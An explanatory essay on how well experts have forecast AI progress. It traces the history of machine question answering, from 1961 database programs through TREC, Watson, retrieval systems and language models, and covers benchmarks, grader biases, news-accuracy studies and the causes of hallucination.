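| Milestone | Forecast made in 2016 | Forecast made in 2022 | Alexander's verdict |
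|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | About 2024 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Answer easily searchable questions with one short answer, better than an expert | About 2023 | 2026 or 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable open-ended questions, better than an expert | About 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
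| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | About 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |

In 2016 the researchers expected robots to fold laundry before computers could do any of the three kinds of question answering. Instead, question answering came first. Alexander estimates that open-ended answers arrived about four years earlier than predicted, while laundry folding missed its predicted date. Robots now fold laundry for some businesses, but matching a shop employee in both quality and speed is harder.

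Alexander's verdicts on question answering are generous. The milestones require a system to find answers on the internet and beat an expert who also has internet access. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it could not search the web, and it made things up. Moving the date to 2024 would still put the open-ended questions ahead of the 2016 forecast, but would make the short factual ones slightly late. The forecast for short factual questions is itself uncertain, since Alexander gives it as 2021 and the published median is 2023.

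Overall, the 2016 forecasts did reasonably well. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the experts had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. He gave them a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if the time to each date had been divided by 1.5.

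A score of 0.21 is only a little better than 0.25. The experts got the overall pace about right but were poor at predicting which tasks AI would solve first. They expected AI to beat the video game Angry Birds in three years, but it still hadn't when Alexander wrote. They expected publishable mathematical research to take 43 years, but AI systems were making publishable advances within ten. For the 2022 forecasts, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order in which tasks were solved.

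If specialists can barely rank tasks by difficulty, a task that stays unsolved longer than expected may just be one they ranked wrongly. That would weaken the argument from slow progress, which treats one long-unsolved task as a sign of how far away the rest are.

### Dates that move with the calendar

The 2022 survey closed less than four months before ChatGPT appeared. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. The experts also put the poker milestone in 2027, although a program had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

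Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds sensible, such as six for something hard but not hopeless, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. If so, the forecast date moves a year later for every year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half of the six years that this habit alone would produce. The date for laundry moved five and a half years later, and the date for open-ended questions moved only one.

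A missed date is weaker evidence of slow progress than it looks. Respondents in 2016 expected robots to do laundry in about six years, and respondents in 2022 expected it in about five. This could mean that robotics had stalled, but it could equally mean that few respondents had ever looked closely at laundry.

Expected dates for AI as a whole moved earlier. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered a third survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. But the expected dates for 15 of the 18 individual tasks that could be compared with 2016 had moved later. Researchers as a group did not treat delays on particular tasks as a reason to expect human-level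 AI later.

Their answers also depended heavily on wording. The 50% date for machines taking over every *occupation* was 2116, almost seventy years after the date for every *task*. Both definitions include physical work, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The same survey can therefore be cited in support of either a short timeline or a long one.

Forecasters with a track record do better than a simple formula, though by less on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession by an average of 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI.

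### Whether scaling up is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran a survey for its 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches, with larger networks, more data and more computing power, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This is the clearest expert support for the view that current methods will fall short, but "scaling up" is narrower than "current methods", and the respondents answered before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026.

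The AAAI result is about methods and not dates, so it is compatible with the 2047 forecast from the 2023 survey. The samples differ, so these figures don't show how many researchers hold both views.

### Go, pronouns and cars

People have also predicted long timelines for other tasks because progress was slow, and some of those predictions can now be checked. In 1997, after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Programmers had been working on Go since the 1960s. A chess program can examine a vast number of continuations, but Go has too many possible moves for that method, and strong players rely on a trained feel for good positions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

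Hut's estimate was much too long, and a cruder method would have done better. For a problem that has gone unsolved for about thirty years, Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives a 39% chance of success within the next nineteen. Nobody could have inferred from the long failure that neural networks would learn the feel for positions that people had not managed to write down as rules.

AlphaGo, however, needed far more games to learn Go than a person does. In the notes to their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues estimated that it had played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000. They therefore asked when a program would beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. The median answer was about 18 years, and Alexander still listed the task as open in 2023. So a program can beat the best players at a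 task without having the ability that people thought the task required. AlphaGo's victory was not good evidence that AI was close to learning like a person, and the years of failure before 2016 had given little reason to think a win at Go was far off.

The Winograd Schema Challenge followed a similar course with language. Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 as a test of common sense. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Because only one word differs, counting which words tend to occur together should not help, and a system should need to know something about how objects fit inside one another.

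At the first formal Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models given some extra training on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%. A later review by Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had developed the test with Levesque, was titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* but did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. Anyone who had argued from the 2016 result that language understanding was decades away would have been wrong about how long the test would last.

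The optimists were wrong about self-driving cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts that company executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as fulfilled. Respondents to the 2016 survey were a little more cautious. Their median date for AI that could outperform human truck drivers was 2027, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 moved that date later.

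Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. It had an estimated 1,800 vehicles in August 2025 and was operating in five American cities by the end of that year. Brooks refuses to call the cars driverless because people still help them remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. Some needed a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets.

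Three famous cases cannot show how often pessimists or optimists are right. They do differ in how much mistakes matter, and that difference bears on robots. A Go program can play millions of games in a computer and lose most of them without harm, and a language model that gets one pronoun in ten wrong still gets an excellent score. A self-driving car operates on real streets, where rare situations matter and a single mistake can kill someone. Robot manipulation is closer to driving in this respect, so the sudden successes at Go and resolving pronouns are a poor guide to how fast robots will improve. The history of driving also suggests that robots may provide limited service in favourable places, with people standing by, long before they are in general use.

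### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has kept a public record of his forecasts and, unlike most people who argue from slow progress, attached dates to them. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He labeled each one "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. He has scored them every January since.

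Brooks's best-known success is his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research already in print. He counts large language models as that thing. The timing was good, and the key paper had appeared in June 2017. But he admits he had no idea it would be language models, and these are themselves deep neural networks, so "beyond deep learning" describes them poorly.

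Brooks thinks his prediction about conversation was too optimistic. He had expected that by 2025 people would be using a system that kept track of long-term context and did not fall into repetitive patterns. He accepts that chatbots avoid the repetition, but says they have no memory that updates beyond the text they are currently processing. Others might judge his prediction more favorably, because some chatbots now save notes from conversations and use them in later ones.

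The most awkward item is Brooks's prediction that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years before he expected it. He does not score this as a plain miss, because remote staff intervene, gig workers are paid to do jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open, and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. But Brooks was too pessimistic if "driverless taxi" has its ordinary meaning of a car that a passenger can order with nobody in the driver's seat.

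His predictions about robots have held up better:

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, by 2040 | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, first product not before 2030 | No demonstration yet, according to Brooks |
| Robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Brooks claimed it early, in August 2026 |
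| Robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | Brooks claimed it early, in August 2026 |

In January 2026 Brooks reported that suction grippers had improved greatly at picking items from jumbled piles. He wrote that progress with jointed hands had been very slow and that learning methods had not sped it up. Some of his own predictions had also been too optimistic. He had thought that a laboratory might demonstrate the parcel robot from 2025 onwards, but now doubted that anyone would deploy one this decade.

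The August 2026 revision, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven predictions before their dates arrived and left 19 open, including dexterous hands. For the two robot predictions of the seven, Brooks argued that more than eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress, so success in the remaining eighteen months was out of the question. Arguments from slow progress are strongest over short periods like this one. A robot that cannot yet reliably help one person out of bed in a laboratory is very unlikely to be doing several such jobs in ordinary homes by the start of 2028, but the same facts are much weaker evidence about 2040.

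"No earlier than" predictions also make pessimists look accurate. Someone who had written "not before 2028" beside every ambitious technology in 2018 would have been right about most of them without knowing anything about robots. The cases in which something did happen are better tests, and Brooks's record on those is mixed. He predicted the date of the next big thing well, but by his own account his date for conversation was too early, and most people would say his date for taxis was too late. He still did far better than the executives on his list.

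Brooks has since added five predictions for the decade ending on 1 January 2036. His prediction about humanoid robots is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic. That makes the prediction hard to score, since two people could watch the same robot hand in 2036 and disagree about whether he was right. A prediction that specified objects, speeds and failure rates would be easier to check.

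## Question answering in tests, 1961 to 2026

Question answering is easier to measure than dexterity because anyone can give two systems the same questions and count the right answers. Researchers have kept such counts since the early 1970s. The counts are mostly trustworthy for short factual answers, but they were still misleading for open-ended answers in 2021, shortly before the field's biggest advance.

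### Questions turned into database searches

The early systems translated a question into a search of a database on one subject. Green and colleagues explained their 1961 program BASEBALL using questions such as "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?" The program's dictionary supplied Team = ? for "who" and Team = Yankees for "the Yankees". The program then marked off the phrases, working backwards from the end of the question, and took "who" as the subject and "the Yankees" as the object. The dictionary entry for "beat" contained a routine that labelled the subject as the winner and the object as the loser. The result was a list: Team (winning) = ?, Team (losing) = Yankees, Month = July, Day = 4. The stored data gave each team's score but not the winner, so the program had to work out who won each game before it could look for a match.

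Every step relied on handwritten rules about words. "Boston" could mean a city or the Red Sox, so its dictionary entry needed a routine for choosing between them. The program treated "score" as a verb if the question had no other main verb, and otherwise as a noun. If a word was missing from the dictionary, the program could only print that word.

LUNAR, which William Woods and colleagues built for NASA, applied the same approach to chemical analyses of the Apollo moon rocks. A geologist could ask how much aluminium the alkali-rich rocks contained on average. According to the McGovern Foundation's *April 4, 1973*, the system had a parser for the grammar, an interpreter for the meaning, and a component that fetched the data. Vice reports that geologists at a 1971 conference typed in 111 questions and LUNAR interpreted 78% correctly. It did much worse with questions from non-geologists, so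 the score depended partly on who was asking.

Such systems also worked outside conferences. In 1978, the planning department of White Plains, New York, put 788 questions to a similar program. Fred Damerau of IBM published all of them, along with the inputs that caused trouble, and judged the results good enough to continue. The approach failed when people tried to extend it to more subjects, because each one needed its own database, dictionary and special routines, and nobody could write them for every subject.

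### Searching text for an answer

In 1999 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of contests run by the US standards agency NIST, added one in which programs answered questions from ordinary text instead of a database. The organisers gave competitors about half a million news articles and 200 factual questions on any subject. A typical program first worked out what kind of thing the answer was, such as a person for "who" or a date for "when". It then searched for articles that shared words with the question and picked out a name or date of the right kind close to those words.

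In that first contest, a program could return five snippets of text for each question, and the best ones found the answer to more than two-thirds of the questions. By 2002 the organisers wanted one exact answer, and the best program got 83% of 500 questions right. So steady engineering was already making progress on short open-domain questions decades ago. But the method could only find facts such as who had done something, not explain why, and it worked only if some article stated the answer in words close to those of the question.

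IBM's Watson came close to the best this design would achieve. In February 2011 it beat two former champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, using about 200 million stored pages and no internet connection. For each clue, Watson generated many candidate answers and searched for passages that supported each one. Separate programs scored the evidence, and a formula with weights learned from old games combined the scores into a probability that the answer was correct. Watson buzzed in only when its best candidate's probability was high enough.

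Watson's most famous mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "Toronto", with low confidence. Its formula used the category only as weak evidence, alongside other evidence, and nothing in the design ruled out a Canadian city. Watson also seldom had to compose an answer, because about 95% of *Jeopardy!* answers are titles of Wikipedia articles.

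### Networks that retrieve and read

Neural networks became the main method after researchers assembled large sets of examples. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD (2016), has more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The answer is always a run of words in the passage, so a network only has to estimate the probability that the answer starts or ends at each word. In early 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba slightly exceeded the human score for exact answers.

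In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each SQuAD passage, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Many of the systems were matching words in the question with words near a possible answer, as the TREC programs had, rather than reading as people do.

SQuAD supplied the passage, so it was not an open-domain test. Google's Natural Questions (2019) used real queries from people who didn't already know the answer, and researchers soon used it to test systems that had to find the passage themselves. These systems have two networks. The first, called the retriever, turns the question and every stored passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and fetches the passages whose vectors best match the question's. The second reads those passages and produces an answer.

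To train the retriever, engineers show it a batch of questions with their correct answers. If **q** is the vector for a question and **a** the vector for its answer, the training reduces the error

−log [ exp(**q**·**a**) / Σ exp(**q**·**a**′) ]

where the sum covers every answer **a**′ in the batch. The error falls when the question's vector moves closer to its own answer's and away from all the others. By the end of 2020, the best retrieve-and-read systems gave an exactly matching answer to about half of the Natural Questions.

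### Why the task looked stuck in 2021

Open-ended question answering was in a far worse state. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) studied ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", which included questions such as how jellyfish function without brains. They built a system that fetched seven passages from Wikipedia and wrote a paragraph. It topped the public leaderboard, and they then investigated why.

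They first replaced the seven passages with random ones. The system's score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. When volunteers compared pairs of answers, 40% of their votes went to the version with relevant passages, 33% to the version with random ones, and the rest were ties. With a setting that made the writing more varied, the random version did slightly better. The system was largely ignoring the retrieved passages it was supposed to base its answers on.

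One explanation was that the test repeated questions from the training data. Krishna and colleagues had workers compare 300 test questions with the most similar questions in the training set. At least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase there, so a network could do well by reusing answers from training.

The scoring was also faulty. ROUGE-L, the standard measure, takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the system's answer and a human one, and calculates what share of each answer it makes up. If the human answer is "boats are painted white to reflect heat", the wrong answer "boats are painted white to hide rust" scores 71% because it shares five of the seven words in order, while the sensible answer "a pale hull stays cooler in the sun" shares none and scores zero.

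Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation questions, more than two well-known retrieval systems, which scored 16.1 and 18.5. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4. A long human answer, compared with the other human answers, scored only 21.2, so a new system that wrote as well as a person would have ranked below theirs. Yet volunteers preferred the human answer to the one from Krishna's system by 68% to 14%.

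Krishna and colleagues concluded that these faults "currently preclude meaningful modeling progress". Their experiments supported only the narrower conclusion that researchers could not tell whether their systems were getting better, so the quotation is not good evidence that progress was slow in 2021. The earlier advice to prefer measurements to a count of years holds only if the measurements track the ability in question, and the 2021 measurements of open-ended answers did not.

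### Language models and web search

The apparent deadlock lasted about nine more months. In December 2021 Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages and quote from them. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people doing this, then used people's judgements of which of two answers was better to improve its responses. On ELI5 questions, graders preferred WebGPT's answer to one written by a person using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a year later.

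The systems differed more in size than in design. Krishna and colleagues had also used a pretrained network, but theirs had 486 million adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3. Their network was pretrained on about 28,000 books published before 1919, while GPT-3 was pretrained mostly on text from the web. WebGPT's developers also trained the model towards answers that people preferred, whereas earlier systems had learned only to imitate the answers in a dataset.

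Without search, a language model has only what training stored in its adjustable numbers. It usually gets facts right when they appear in thousands of training documents, but often gets them wrong when they appear only once or twice.

The 1961 program BASEBALL held data for a single season, so the Yankees question didn't need to specify a year. A current chatbot with search has to ask for the year or assume one. The model then writes a search query, and a separate program runs it and adds the results to the text that the model is continuing. If the page covers the wrong year, or the Yankees played twice that day, the model can write another query. It then writes a sentence giving the opponent and perhaps the score. The same procedure works for questions about moon rocks or tax law, without a new dictionary. Systems built for research can search dozens or hundreds of times for one question,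 and developers use reinforcement learning to favour sequences of searches that end in a correct answer.

Three tests cover different parts of this ability:

- SimpleQA (OpenAI, 2024) has 4,326 questions with one short answer, chosen because GPT-4 had trouble with them.
- Humanity's Last Exam (Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, 2025) has 2,500 questions from specialists, many at the level of doctoral research.
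- BrowseComp (OpenAI, 2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, was helped by ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. It is Plastic Man. People who were allowed to give up after two hours solved 29% of the questions.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
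|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, without search | GPT-4o, 38% (October 2024) | Gemini 3 Pro, 72% on a cleaned-up subset (November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without search | OpenAI's o1, under 10% (January 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro, 37.5% (November 2025) |
| BrowseComp, with search | GPT-4o, 2% (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6, 84% (February 2026) |

Developers have released stronger models since then, so the last column understates what systems can do in late 2026. Web search also raises scores a great deal. By early 2025, some systems with web access scored more than 90% on SimpleQA.

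A perfect score on Humanity's Last Exam may be impossible because its answer key appears to contain errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers did their own check and found a rate of about 18%. All three tests ask mainly for short answers that can be checked against a key, so rapid gains on them are only indirect evidence of progress on open-ended questions.

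### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models that score well on hard questions can still fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times.

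If a model gets *c* of the six tries right, the chance that four tries picked at random are all right is

*c*(*c* − 1)(*c* − 2)(*c* − 3)/360

A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but only 33% on this stricter measure. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all sixteen answers are right, so one wrong answer can cut a family's score from 100% to 33%.

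On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When all sixteen answers had to be right, their average fell to 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Astra got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all of its failures were on a few questions that it missed every time. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always missed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

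About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Reasoning longer before answering helped much less with pictures than with text. When the testers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its consistency score fell from 98% to 55% on maths and symbols, but only from 70% to 67% on pictures. These errors are mostly minor for a chatbot, but a robot that misjudges where an object is will miss it.

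"Easy for people" needs qualification. Individual human testers got 91% of the original questions right, even after Kelly and colleagues had removed every question that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The best models scored higher on a single try. Someone with an independent 91% chance on each of four variants would get all four right only about 68% of the time. Nobody asked the testers to repeat the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 86%.

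Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong. The test is therefore good for finding weaknesses but can't be used to estimate how often models fail on ordinary questions.

*HumanVQA* (2026) gives little sign that current methods lack some ingredient of vision, which we would expect to make every model fail on the same pictures. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of 518 picture questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, and only two questions were missed by nine or more models. Kelly and colleagues found more overlap in failures, including one spatial question that 15 of the 18 models missed, probably in part because they had chosen questions that caused failures.

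### Choosing what to ask

Most tests include all the information a system needs to answer. Medical exams do too, as Dominic King of Microsoft AI pointed out in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." A doctor has to decide what to ask, and the right question depends on the last answer.

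Microsoft researchers built a test around this difficulty and published the results in *Science* on 22 October 2026, the same day Microsoft AI released its announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier version, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains the set-up. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

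If someone orders a test that is not in the file, this second model invents a plausible result. Nori and colleagues had tried replying "not available", but that showed the doctor was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the model's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests that would distinguish between them, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs, and one checks the others' work for consistency.

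凤凰网's *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and settled on a vague combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's past gastric bypass surgery and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it. Searching a database or extracting a phrase from a document could not have solved this case, because the relevant facts were given only on request.

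On the 304 hard cases, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, who were generalists working alone. In practice, a doctor with a case this strange would call a specialist. The journal published many of the cases before the models were trained, so some may have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases separate, partly to check for this. A simulation also can't show whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital, where patients will use the system while physicians assess them independently.

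Most of the ability came from the language model itself, not the five-doctor arrangement. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 alone was right in 78.6% of cases, compared with 79.9% when it played the panel. For o3, the panel mainly saved money, cutting the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397, although it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across a range of models. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 49.3% alone, so the models had improved greatly from one generation to the next.

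### How graders mislead

A diagnosis has a correct answer, so Nori and colleagues could have another language model grade each proposed diagnosis against the true one. The model used a five-point scale written by physicians. A score of four or five counted as correct and meant that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis. Physicians then graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

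Kelly and colleagues also used a language model to mark answers. They checked every question on which a model had failed and found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been defensible. But they didn't check the answers marked correct in the same way, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted. This is probably a minor problem for short answers with an answer key.

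Open-ended questions have no answer key, so graders have tried substitutes. In 2003 the TREC organisers introduced questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" Assessors listed the facts that a good answer should contain, marked some as vital, and penalised overly long answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses a similar idea on a larger scale. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians helped write criteria, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, and a language model checks whether the answer meets each one. Such lists work well for finding omissions, but graders can miss an error that nobody thought to include.

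The main alternative is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, mostly computer science students, found this hard. They took about two minutes per pair and often knew too little about the subject to tell which answer was right. People who can't tell tend to reward what they can judge, such as length, fluency and confidence. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned chat version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a public leaderboard based on such votes, and it ranked second. The version that Meta released to the public ranked 32nd on the same leaderboard.

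Language models used as judges have related faults. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another, but that AI judges could favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. Judging the answers in both orders and averaging the results deals with the order bias, but the bias towards length is harder to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better.

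The evidence that computers now answer open-ended questions well is therefore weaker than the evidence for short ones, though the size of the improvement makes up for much of this. No plausible bias in the graders could explain the difference between the 2021 system, which answered that boats might be white to help pirates spot them, and a system that reaches an unexpected diagnosis of scurvy. Bias matters more when comparing two current models whose scores are a few points apart. Even a model with very good test scores can still make errors in everyday use.

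### Was pretraining a current method?

Pretraining made the difference between 2021 and today, so the argument from slow progress depends on whether its supporters had ruled pretraining out. AI Impacts listed open-ended question answering as unsolved in 2019, and pretraining counts as a current method by the definition it used then, because engineers already knew the technique. OpenAI had published the first GPT model in June 2018, Google had followed with BERT that October, and researchers had described training from human preferences in 2017. Systems had been fetching documents to answer questions since at least the TREC contests. Anyone who used question answering in 2019 to argue that known techniques would not be enough was wrong about that task.

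A sceptic can answer that this is too generous. In 2018 most people understood deep learning as training a network on labelled examples of one task. A single network that learns from raw text and then handles thousands of tasks is arguably a new idea, and Brooks counts it as one. The case is even stronger for the reinforcement learning that trains models such as o3 to reason at length before answering, since OpenAI released the first such model only in 2024. This training may also explain much of the rise from 49% to 79% on the diagnosis cases.

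But even if this reply is correct and the old methods were inadequate, the sceptics were still wrong to expect a long wait. The missing idea was already in print by 2018, and ChatGPT reached the public four years later.

The same dispute could arise over robots. If a robot hand matches a person's in 2032 after engineers add touch sensors and a thousand times more recorded movements, one side will call that a current method with more data, and the other will call it the new idea they had said was missing. People who cite manipulation as evidence against current methods should say now which of those changes, if it led to success, would prove them wrong.

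## Question answering in use: errors that remain

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't already know the answer, so they can't easily spot errors. Some of the best evidence of how often chatbots are wrong comes from questions about the news, because professional journalists can check the answers.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to the broadcasters' questions about current affairs.

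According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant fault. In 31%, the sources were missing, misleading or wrong, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Reuters reported that ChatGPT had named Francis as the current pope after his death. Including minor faults, 81% of the answers had some kind of problem, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

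The 45% overstates how often the assistants got the facts wrong, because it counts an answer as faulty if it is correct but credits the wrong newspaper. That error matters a great deal to the newspaper, but the 20% is more relevant to whether computers can answer questions. Gemini also accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The full report by the EBU and BBC found significant sourcing faults in 72% of Gemini's answers and in less than 25% of the answers from each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. A gap that wide between products built on similar language models suggests that much of the trouble came from how Google had set up Gemini's citations.

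The study has no human comparison, such as journalists answering the same questions in a few seconds and being marked in the same way. The judges worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience, which may have influenced borderline verdicts, but not the verdict about the pope.

The share of answers about BBC news with significant faults fell from 51% in a BBC study published in February 2025 to 37% in the BBC's part of the later study. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and those figures describe assistants that are now more than a year old. Over the same period, the share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's yearly surveys.

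Bad sourcing often goes unnoticed. Reeves (2026) points out in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford checked the links given in answers to medical questions. They split each answer into statements and had a language model compare each one with its cited source. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. An unsupported statement can still be true, but the reader can't tell from the citation.

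### Why models state falsehoods fluently

Plausible falsehoods from language models are usually called "hallucinations". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the most influential recent account of their cause. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

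Their explanation begins with pretraining. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and asks which are which. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from two correction terms that are usually small,

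rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes on the true-or-false test

If a model can't tell true from false at all on some subject, it gets half the test wrong, and nearly everything it writes about that subject will be false.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns they can learn, but no pattern lets them work out a person's birthday. Suppose that one in five birthday statements in the training text is about a person whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about one in five further statements from the same source would be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will produce birthdays for such people about as often, and nearly all of them will be false, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. So we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even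 if the training text contains no errors.

This proof applies to models that have only been pretrained, not to AI in general. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it would be useless for imitating human writing, which is what pretraining trains models to do.

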